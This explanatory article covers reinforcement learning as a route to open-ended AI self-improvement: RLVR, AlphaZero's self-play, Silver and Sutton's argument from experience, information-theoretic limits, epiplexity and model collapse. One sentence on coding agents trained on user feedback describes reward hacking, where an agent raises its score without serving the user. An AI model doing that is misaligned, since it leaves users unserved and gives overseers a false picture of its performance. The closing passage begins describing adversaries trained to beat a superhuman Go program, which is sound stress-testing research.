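# Open-ended self-improvement through reinforcement learning without a fixed dataset

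## What does it mean to learn from an environment instead of a dataset?

Open-ended self-improvement through reinforcement learning is the idea that an AI system could keep improving without limit by acting, receiving a score and adjusting itself, with no fixed set of examples to restrict what it learns. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning based on trial and error, is decades old, and its best-known early successes came in games such as backgammon, chess and Go. Since late 2024, AI companies have also applied it on a large scale to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

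### Imitation and trial and error

The most common way to train a neural network is to have it imitate examples. Engineers gather examples of the behaviour they want, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its output resembles the examples. A language model usually goes through this twice. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, which produces a base model. In instruction fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce sample answers to sample questions. In both stages, the examples exist before training begins and don't change in response to what the network does.

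Reinforcement learning replaces the examples in a dataset with a loop. An agent receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy, which today is usually a neural network. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The environment can be a game, a proof checker, a simulator or the real world. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. After some rollouts, a learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions with good results become more likely, and the loop starts again.

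*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to illustrate learning from an environment. The thermostat observes the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, the policy learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm, without being given any record of correct switching.

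Without such a record, the agent gets a reward only for what it did. An imitator sees the right answer to every example, but the agent gets no information about the actions it didn't try, so it has to try some whose value is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a simple method in which the agent takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one on a small share of steps.

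### One update, for a coding agent

Lambert also gives a programming task, to write a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that the function returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise, though some set-ups give partial credit. The policy is a language model, the action is the whole program, and the environment is the software that runs the tests.

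Suppose the model writes eight programs for this one prompt. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities its network computes, so the eight differ. Two pass and six fail, which makes the average reward 0.25. A policy-gradient update then makes one adjustment for each program:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

In this formula, θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt and y for the program. π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes that program given the prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, here the average reward of 0.25. The step size α is small. For each passing program, r − b is 0.75, so the update makes the program more likely. For each failing one, r − b is −0.25, so the update makes it less likely, with a third of the weight. Algorithms such as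 PPO and GRPO, which language-model developers use widely, differ mainly in how they compare an output with the average and how they limit the size of each step.

The formula contains no correct program written by a human and no information about which line was wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which every token of an answer receives the same reward. When a program fails, training therefore makes its good lines less likely along with the faulty one. It takes many samples for training to favor the habits that recur in passing programs.

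If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, r equals b for each of them and the parameters do not change. A policy that never succeeds therefore has nothing to learn from, which is one reason engineers start from a base model that already writes passable code, rather than from random parameters as they often do in games.

### Verifiable rewards

The test software in this example is a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Many tasks have no verifier. For example, no test can establish that an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful. To train for such qualities, companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model's predictions then serve as the reward.

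*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open language model, kept the rest of this setup but replaced the reward model with a verification function. It introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its formula also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the one that training started with. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" is the broader term because it covers both mathematics problems, which may have a single answer to match, and programming tasks, where a set of unit tests can accept many different correct programs.

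RLVR is now a standard stage in building language models that reason at length before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an unusually bare version of it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek skipped the imitation of sample answers entirely and trained the base model with rewards from fixed rules, which matched final answers, executed code and checked the format of the output. The model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning to start from, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

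### Why the training data change as the policy changes

RLVR still draws its prompts from a fixed dataset, but the current policy generates the answers, so the training data changes as the policy does. Suppose that early in training most of the failing Fibonacci programs mishandle n = 0. The updates make that mistake rare, and later updates act on the remaining failures, which have other causes. When the agent returns to a problem, it gets answers from its current policy, whereas an imitator would train on the same text every time. Lambert notes that instruction fine-tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while RLVR may make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems.

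In self-play, copies or roles of one agent supply each other's opponents or tasks, so more of the data changes as the agent learns. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, chooses the moves for both sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its training, which starts from a network with random parameters. Guided by the network, a search procedure looks ahead through possible continuations and selects each move. At the end, the game is scored −1, 0 or +1 according to its rules. Training then adjusts the network to predict that result and to favour the moves that the search favoured, and the adjusted network plays the next games. This update differs from the policy gradient, but the loop is the same. The games get better because the opponent improves along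 with the player, as Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported of AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor.

Reinforcement learning does not strictly require fresh data. On-policy methods learn from actions of the current policy, while off-policy methods can also learn from other sources, including old rollouts and human demonstrations. But freshness matters in practice to the company behind the programming editor Cursor, which trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours: release a version, collect billions of tokens of interaction, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it again. They keep the cycle short so that the model in training is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. Staler data, they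 say, would make a noisy process harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Data from users can also be static. The first training stage in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses recorded shopping sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent writes new recommendations for those past situations, and the item the customer bought serves as the verifiable reward. No customer responds to the new recommendations. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning after release, because an agent that cannot be optimal and still receives a reward signal in use loses performance indefinitely if it learns only when people decide to update it.

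### Four meanings of "without a dataset"

Claims that a system learns "without a dataset" or "without human data" conflate four conditions. The system may have no human examples to imitate, no fixed list of tasks, a reward that no human wrote, or an environment that no human built. It can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

| | AlphaZero | Language model trained on test results | Coding agent learning from its users |
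|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples? | None; play starts at random | Yes, in pretraining; the reinforcement stage can do without sample solutions | Yes, in pretraining |
| Fixed list of tasks? | One game, against an opponent that keeps changing | Usually, a fixed set of prompts | No; users bring new tasks |
| Human-written reward? | Yes; the rules define win, draw and loss | Yes; people choose the tests or answer keys | In part; engineers write the rule that turns users' responses into a number |
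| Human-built environment? | Yes; a program that applies the rules | Yes; software that runs the tests | In part; the software is built, the users and their projects are not simulated |

All three systems depend on human input in some way. AlphaZero comes closest to learning without human examples, but its environment consists entirely of rules that people invented. The language model has the least freedom in its tasks, and Lambert attributes progress in RLVR mainly to the variety and depth of the available problems. If those problems run out, the prompt list limits learning much as a text corpus would.

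The coding agent's tasks and part of its environment come from outside. Jackson and colleagues train on real users because, they say, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. People are part of this loop as something the agent acts on and observes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton point out that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. The weak point is the rule that turns users' responses into a number, since an agent may find ways to raise the number without serving the user, which is known as reward hacking.

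### Improving, surpassing people and improving without limit

"Self-improvement" can refer to weaker or stronger claims. An agent improves if its policy scores better after training than before, as the thermostat's does. It improves past human level if it becomes better than the best people at the task, as AlphaZero did in chess, shogi and Go. Its improvement is open-ended if it keeps getting better with no fixed ceiling. An agent can pass the best human players and then level off, and a thermostat that already keeps the room at 70°F can't improve further. Showing that an agent improves, even past human level, therefore does not show that its improvement is open-ended. The question here is whether reinforcement learning can produce open-ended improvement.

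*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) proposes a precise definition of open-endedness, based on an observer who watches what a system produces, such as successive policies, and tries to predict what it will produce later. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there is always a less predictable product still to come. They are learnable if seeing more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. A television showing random noise is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that jumps between unrelated channels stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

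Hughes and colleagues also separate systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon from systems that remain so over any horizon. They place AdA, an agent trained across a huge range of simulated tasks, in the first group, with a horizon of about a month. The distinction is useful because every training run stops. A curve that is still rising at the end shows that any ceiling lies higher, but claiming that a system is open-ended over any horizon requires an argument for why the rise would continue.

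Their definition measures surprise to an observer, which is not quite the same as improvement. They count AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, as open-ended to a human observer because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its previous ones. They add that it is superhuman only in a narrow domain, and that this kind of self-play cannot by itself produce new science. Go is also a finite game, so a player that never made a mistake could not improve its results against perfect opponents, however novel its moves looked to people.

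### A fixed learning algorithm

What gets improved is also ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the policy's parameters from the algorithm that updates them, which takes in the old parameters and the latest experience and returns new parameters. People designed that algorithm in all the systems described so far. AlphaZero's policy changed enormously between its first game and its last, but the algorithm that updated it stayed the same.

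Self-improvement here means an agent improving its policy under a fixed learning algorithm. Some researchers use the term for a more radical case, in which a system rewrites the learning algorithm itself. Google DeepMind has taken a step in that direction with a system that used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms that outperformed human-designed ones. The two kinds can overlap, since a language model that becomes good enough at programming could work on the code that trains its successor. They still raise different questions. A better algorithm may extract more from each rollout, but the rollouts still have to contain something to learn.

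## Why might an environment teach more than any fixed dataset?

The best-known case for learning from an environment is the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. They predict that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience and surpass people in many fields by doing so. The essay contains no mathematics, and information theory supports some of its premises better than others.

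### The argument from experience

The argument has five premises:

1. Imitating people can make a system competent at a great many tasks, but probably can't make it better than people at many of the important ones.
2. In mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie beyond what people understand today, so no existing human data contains them.
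4. Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the agent improves. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data won't do, because a strong agent soon outgrows it.
5. An agent's own experience meets this need, because a better agent tries different things and the environment responds to what it tries.

Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually far exceed the amount of human data used in today's systems. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

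The argument depends least on the premise about supply, which is a forecast from 2025. Even an endless supply of text about what people already know might leave out what nobody knows. Silver and Sutton support this stronger point with examples from the history of science. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics, and one from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent cut off from the world would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

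The agents Silver and Sutton have in mind differ from chatbots, which mostly handle short exchanges and carry little from one to the next. A health agent might follow a person's sleep and activity for months, and a science agent might operate a telescope or a robotic arm. Such an agent would take its rewards from the effects of its actions, rather than from a person's advance judgement of them. It would plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows an action, and correct that model whenever a prediction was wrong. The agent could learn only as fast as it could observe results in the world. A new drug, for example, would still need trials that take time, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally limit the pace of self-improvement.

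They also explain why the idea has returned. Earlier reinforcement-learning agents mastered simulators with precise rewards but not the real world, where goals are vague. Most researchers moved to language models trained on human text because these could handle far more kinds of task, but the models lacked AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Agents that operate ordinary computers now give reinforcement learning much more to act on.

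The word "experience" covers two rather different things here. When AlphaProof submits a proof, rules that people wrote determine the checker's answer, whereas no human rule determines the result of a laboratory agent's experiment. The argument from the history of science concerns experiments, but the most striking successes in the essay, AlphaProof and AlphaZero, come from closed systems of rules. It isn't obvious that success in one setting is evidence about the other.

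### Two companies founded on the argument

Both authors have since started companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver was leaving Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II.

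Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account of the company, describes a plan to scale up reinforcement learning without pretraining or human data. This plan is stricter than the essay's approach, in which AlphaProof starts with human proofs and a little human data can guide a lot of autonomous learning.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's startup, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes their goal as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview, the founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs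 continual updating, a view they call the big world hypothesis.

The money and the hires show that serious people believe the argument. Whether it is correct depends partly on what a fixed dataset can contain.

### The ceiling on a fixed dataset

Let W stand for the unknown facts about the world, D for a dataset, and θ for the parameters of a model trained on D. The mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which D reduces uncertainty about W. Training uses only D and random numbers unrelated to W. The parameters therefore provide no information about W beyond what D provides, that is, I(W; θ | D) = 0.

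The chain rule of information theory splits the information in D and θ together in two ways:

I(W; D, θ) = I(W; D) + I(W; θ | D) = I(W; θ) + I(W; D | θ)

In the first split, the second term is zero. In the other, I(W; D | θ) cannot be negative. It follows that

I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; D)

This is the data-processing inequality, which holds for any network design and any amount of computing power. It also covers synthetic data, because any documents written by a model trained on D are computed from D.

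Suppose one of eight switches turns on a lamp, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Identifying it takes 3 bits. The dataset records a single trial, in which someone pressed switches 1 to 4 together and the lamp stayed dark. That trial provides 1 bit and leaves four candidates. A model can't rule out any more switches by training longer on this record or generating more text about it.

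The inequality allows a model trained on human data to surpass people. The model is limited by the information in the whole dataset, which no one person has read and which includes consequences that nobody has drawn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery and has to predict the culprit's name. The model must reason from the clues to the culprit, which the novelist may never have had to do, having picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

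They also tested this on a small scale. They generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and showed a network each sequence along with only part of its table. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the missing part from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data did no such estimation. A learner that imitates data can thus acquire a skill that the source of the data never used, which weakens the premise that imitation can't take a learner beyond human ability.

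### What each observation adds

An agent that acts is not confined to D. At step t it chooses an action Aₜ on the basis of its history hₜ₋₁, which consists of D and all earlier actions and observations, and the world returns an observation Oₜ. Applying the chain rule step by step gives the information in the history after n steps:

I(W; hₙ) = I(W; D) + Σₜ I(W; Oₜ | hₜ₋₁, Aₜ)

The agent computes its actions from its history and random numbers, so they contribute no terms of their own. Interaction therefore adds only the sum over observations to the dataset. No term in that sum is negative, so each observation can raise the ceiling.

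But it need not rise. Each term equals the agent's uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew W completely. The agent learns nothing about the world if it can already predict the result, because both uncertainties are zero, or if the result is pure noise, because they are equal.

In the lamp example, the agent can press switches 5 and 6 together. Either result leaves two candidates, so the agent gains 1 bit, and one more press finds the right switch. Pressing switch 1 again would gain nothing. Once the agent has found the switch, it can learn nothing from further presses, because its total information gain can never exceed the uncertainty that D left. Observation can add information without end only if there is always more to find out about the world, which is roughly the big world hypothesis.

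A larger dataset would also raise the ceiling, but interaction lets the agent choose its observations, so it can look where it is most uncertain. It can also intervene. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that different mechanisms can produce the same observations, and that telling them apart takes interventions or further assumptions. For example, a long record of barometer readings and storms fits the theory that a falling needle causes storms. An agent could refute that theory by moving the needle by hand and seeing that no storm follows.

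All of this assumes that the environment's responses depend on W. A simulator's responses depend on its code. An agent that hasn't seen the code can learn about it by acting, but it learns about the real world only as far as the code models it accurately. Silver and Sutton count measurements from a materials simulator among the signals that could ground an agent's learning. By this derivation, such measurements can reveal consequences of the simulator's physics, but they can't correct an error in it.

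### The puzzle of AlphaZero

For AlphaZero, every term in the sum is zero. It starts with the rules of Go, so no fact about the game is uncertain in Shannon's sense. The rules determine each position from the previous position and the move, and the result of each game from the final position. Yet AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play.

Kolmogorov complexity, the other standard measure of information, leads to the same odd conclusion. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A computation f can raise it only by about the length of f:

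K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Suppose AlphaZero takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long string that looks random. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and the seed would then reproduce the finished network exactly, given enough time. The network occupies megabytes, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Real coin flips in place of the generator would add information to the network, but it would be information about the coins.

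By both measures, then, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures are wrong for the purpose, because both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules of Go alone, so playing millions of games would teach it nothing. A real player has limited computing power and can know the rules without knowing how to win.

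### Epiplexity

Their replacement is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. The definition considers every program P that can assign probabilities to data, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Among these it selects the program that makes the following total as small as possible:

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

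Here X is the data and |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help, which is small when the program predicts well. Let M be the program with the smallest total. Then the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy of the data are

S_T(X) = |M| and H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/M(X)

Epiplexity is thus the size of the best model the learner has enough compute to run, and time-bounded entropy is how much of the data that model still can't predict. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no model beats guessing. The string 010101... has little of either, while ordinary English text has a lot of both.

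Under these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator turns a seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, but the output still has only k bits of Shannon entropy. Assuming, as is standard, that secure generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to n for any observer limited to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. However, all the information created this way is random. They prove much less about structure, only that the epiplexity of some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Logarithmic growth is very slow, so the case that computation creates useful amounts of structure rests on experiments.

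Researchers measure epiplexity by training neural networks, since nobody can search through all programs. The simpler method uses the training curve. Just before the network trains on each new piece of data, the experimenter records its loss, which measures in bits how poorly the network predicted that piece. The experimenter then subtracts the finished network's loss on the same piece and adds up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training.

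This estimate isn't rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The stricter method is two to ten times slower, and the simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

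### Three rules of nearly the same length

The clearest experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. They filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language-model networks to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset contained 100 million tokens.

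| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

The three generating programs have almost the same length and took the same computation to run. Neither length nor computation predicts how much a learner can get out of the result. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and a network can improve its predictions by learning the kinds of pattern and what happens when they collide. If Go resembles rule 54, that would explain how a large network can learn so much from a game with a few short rules.

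A second experiment with rule 54 shows that this structure depends on how much computation the learner has. Finzi and colleagues let some networks work through the intermediate rows one at a time instead of jumping to the final one. These networks did worse than the ones that jumped until they had a certain amount of computation. Beyond that point, they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the short rule itself and no longer needed any knowledge of patterns. By the same logic, openings and the relative values of pieces are useful only to players who can't calculate everything.

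The structure a network learns isn't necessarily useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, with the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Predicting moves from a final position is harder, and with enough computation it produced higher epiplexity, a measure of how much a network has learned. The networks trained that way were much more accurate at judging which side had the better position, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether what a network learns helps it win, whereas AlphaZero is rewarded for winning.

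Their calculations also suggest why an environment can teach more than a fixed dataset even when the environment's rules are fully known. For networks that follow the usual scaling laws, the amount of structure that unlimited computation can extract from a dataset of N tokens grows in proportion to N^(1−β), where β, a number below 1, describes how fast the loss falls with more training data. A collection of recorded games therefore limits how much can be learned from it. Only more games can raise that limit, and a program that applies the rules can produce them whenever the learner needs them. The formula assumes data of one kind, so it doesn't cover self-play in which the games also get better.

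### Two sources of gain

An environment can help an agent in two ways. It can supply observations that the agent's existing information doesn't determine, which raises the ceiling set by the data-processing inequality. It can also give the agent a reason to compute and a way to check the results, so that the agent can use more of the consequences of rules it already knows. Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction between acquiring new evidence and enlarging what a learner can search. They compare the gain from computation to factoring a large integer, because the integer determines its factors but finding them still takes computation.

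A new theorem follows from axioms that are already in the training data, so in principle an agent needs only enough computation to reach it. The melting point of a material that nobody has made may not follow from anything on record. Silver and Sutton treat both as lying beyond human data. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs show that computation can reach theorems, but they are not evidence that an agent could find such a melting point without a laboratory.

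Many environments offer both kinds of gain. When a coding agent runs its own program against unit tests, the result usually follows from the code and the rules of the programming language, so the gain is mostly computational. When it calls an undocumented service run by another company, the response is a new observation. Zenil and colleagues describe science as alternating between the two. Scientists use a theory to choose a calculation or an experiment, then use the result to revise the theory.

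Games and the real world also limit learning in different ways. A computer could in principle work through every position in a finite game, though for Go that is far out of reach. Observing the real world takes money and time, and an agent has to wait for the world to respond.

### Why copying oneself gives no direction

Neither source of gain helps unless training changes the agent in the right direction. Zenil and colleagues use a short piece of mathematics to show how a loop can fail this test. Suppose a model generates texts with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R learns to predict samples of those texts. The successor's average loss is

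average of log 1/R(X) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The entropy H(Q) depends only on the original model, and the KL divergence is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the original. In practice, the successor learns from a finite sample and drifts away from the original at random. Over many generations, this drift can destroy variety, a failure called model collapse.

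The policy-gradient update leads to the same result. If every output y has the same weight, whether good or bad, the average update is proportional to

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1. Without differences in reward, reinforcement learning on one's own output leads nowhere on average. The factor (r − b) supplies the direction.

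Selecting among a model's outputs can also teach a successor more than imitating all of them would. Suppose a model's programs pass their tests a quarter of the time, and developers train a successor to imitate only the ones that passed. A successor that did this perfectly would pass every time on that task, even though it learned only from the earlier model's output. Zenil and colleagues insist that such a filter counts as part of the learning system, since training on the loss function alone would fit the model to whatever distribution it was given.

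Their result rules out less than the paper's subtitle suggests. The subtitle says that self-improvement is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, their term for building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. They allow that a neural network may do this, and they say that some leading AI developers already build it into their systems. Their thesis, which they describe as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem, applies strictly to a loop whose only objective is to reproduce its own output.

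### Autonomy and isolation

Zenil and colleagues distinguish between a self-improving system that works without humans and one that is isolated from evidence. A scientific agent could read instruments, run experiments and submit conjectures to independent checks with hardly any human labour, so it would be autonomous but not isolated. A loop becomes isolated when its training targets, judgements and evidence all come from the same model, with no independent way to detect its errors.

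| Loop | What selects the successor's behaviour | Does the copying result apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on its own unfiltered text | The model's own probabilities | Yes |
| A model trained on the answers it rates highest | The model's own ratings | Not strictly, but the ratings may reward agreement with itself |
| Self-play at Go | The rules of the game | No |
| A theorem prover that writes its own conjectures | A proof checker | No |
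| An agent that runs experiments | The results of the experiments | No |

Self-play can correct a policy's mistakes because the policy has no control over the rules. AlphaZero learns only from its own games, but if it comes to favour a bad move, it will start losing to opponents that exploit the mistake, and those losses will count against the move however high a probability the network gave it. Search also helps by combining the network's predictions with the rules and extra computation, so the network usually learns to favour better moves than it would have chosen alone.

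A model that rates its own answers is harder to classify. Checking an answer can be easier than writing one, so a model that spends extra computation on checking might produce ratings more accurate than its first attempts. Training on those ratings could then improve the model without any new observations. But if the ratings share the errors of the answers, training will reinforce those errors. The copying result doesn't show which of these happens, and the balance may shift during training.

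Fixed rules are also limiting because they fix the task. Zenil and colleagues point out that a chess score defines a bounded problem, whereas an agent that kept widening its competence would eventually have to improve how it evaluates itself. This is already necessary in science, where a system studying an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which apparent regularities come from the instruments themselves. It has no win condition for judging those choices.

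## Do agents in games and simulated worlds go on improving?

Games have a win condition, and they have produced some of the fastest and best-documented self-improvement so far. DeepMind's board-game programs went from random play to playing far better than the best human players in hours or days. Their ratings climbed steeply and then flattened, and an agent trained in a far more varied simulated world also levelled off. These plateaus have different causes, which recent theory helps to distinguish.

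### How search and the policy improve each other

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a Go position and returns a probability for every move, called its policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose each move, the program combines the network with a search that tries out continuations. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), each search ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds.

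A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play. At each position s along the way, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions they reached. The search tries a move early if the network rates it highly, but the move's bonus U shrinks with every visit, and after that the search keeps choosing it only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. At the end of the search, the program is most likely to play the moves with the most visits.

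Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 5%, but the search finds better positions after the second move and runs 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations through it. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move towards 75%. The next search starts from this better guess and spends fewer simulations on weaker moves. Training also moves the network's estimate of the chance of winning towards the result of each game. Because the rules of Go decide that result, training on it keeps correcting the evaluations that the search depends on.

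Throughout training, AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than its network did alone. After 40 days, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The network therefore still had a much stronger player to imitate, so a shortage of better moves is unlikely to have slowed the program's improvement. The network itself may have limited progress more. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games, a newer type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points.

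### Where the rating curves bend

The first AlphaGo Zero run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained an identical network to imitate strong human players. That network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

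A second run of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The trained program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. Improvement had slowed a great deal by the end of the run. The first run took a day and a half to get from random play to the level of AlphaGo Lee, which had an Elo rating of 3,739. The 40-day run finished about 1,450 points higher.

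In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to three games with AlphaZero. They trained a separate network for each game for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games.

| Game | Training time | Overtook an earlier champion after | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
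| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

In Go, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee about a tenth of the way through its training. By the end, it was about 80 Elo points stronger than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Independent runs reached similar strength, so this pattern of improvement was repeatable.

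A flat rating curve in chess can mean that a player has stopped finding better moves, or that better moves no longer change its results against its opponents. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. As programs approach perfect play, they draw more of their games, and their ratings bunch together even if one of them is stronger. AlphaZero drew 84% of its games against Stockfish, but it also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

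Self-play ratings also don't measure how an agent handles strategies that its opponents never try. In its announcement of the full *AlphaZero* results, DeepMind acknowledged that AI systems that master a specific skill often fail when the task changes slightly. Later work on Go found that a superhuman player can fail even when the task stays the same.

### A superhuman player that loses to a trick

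KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries solely to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching for a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not inspect its parameters, and it started training against weak early versions of KataGo so that it could win some games.

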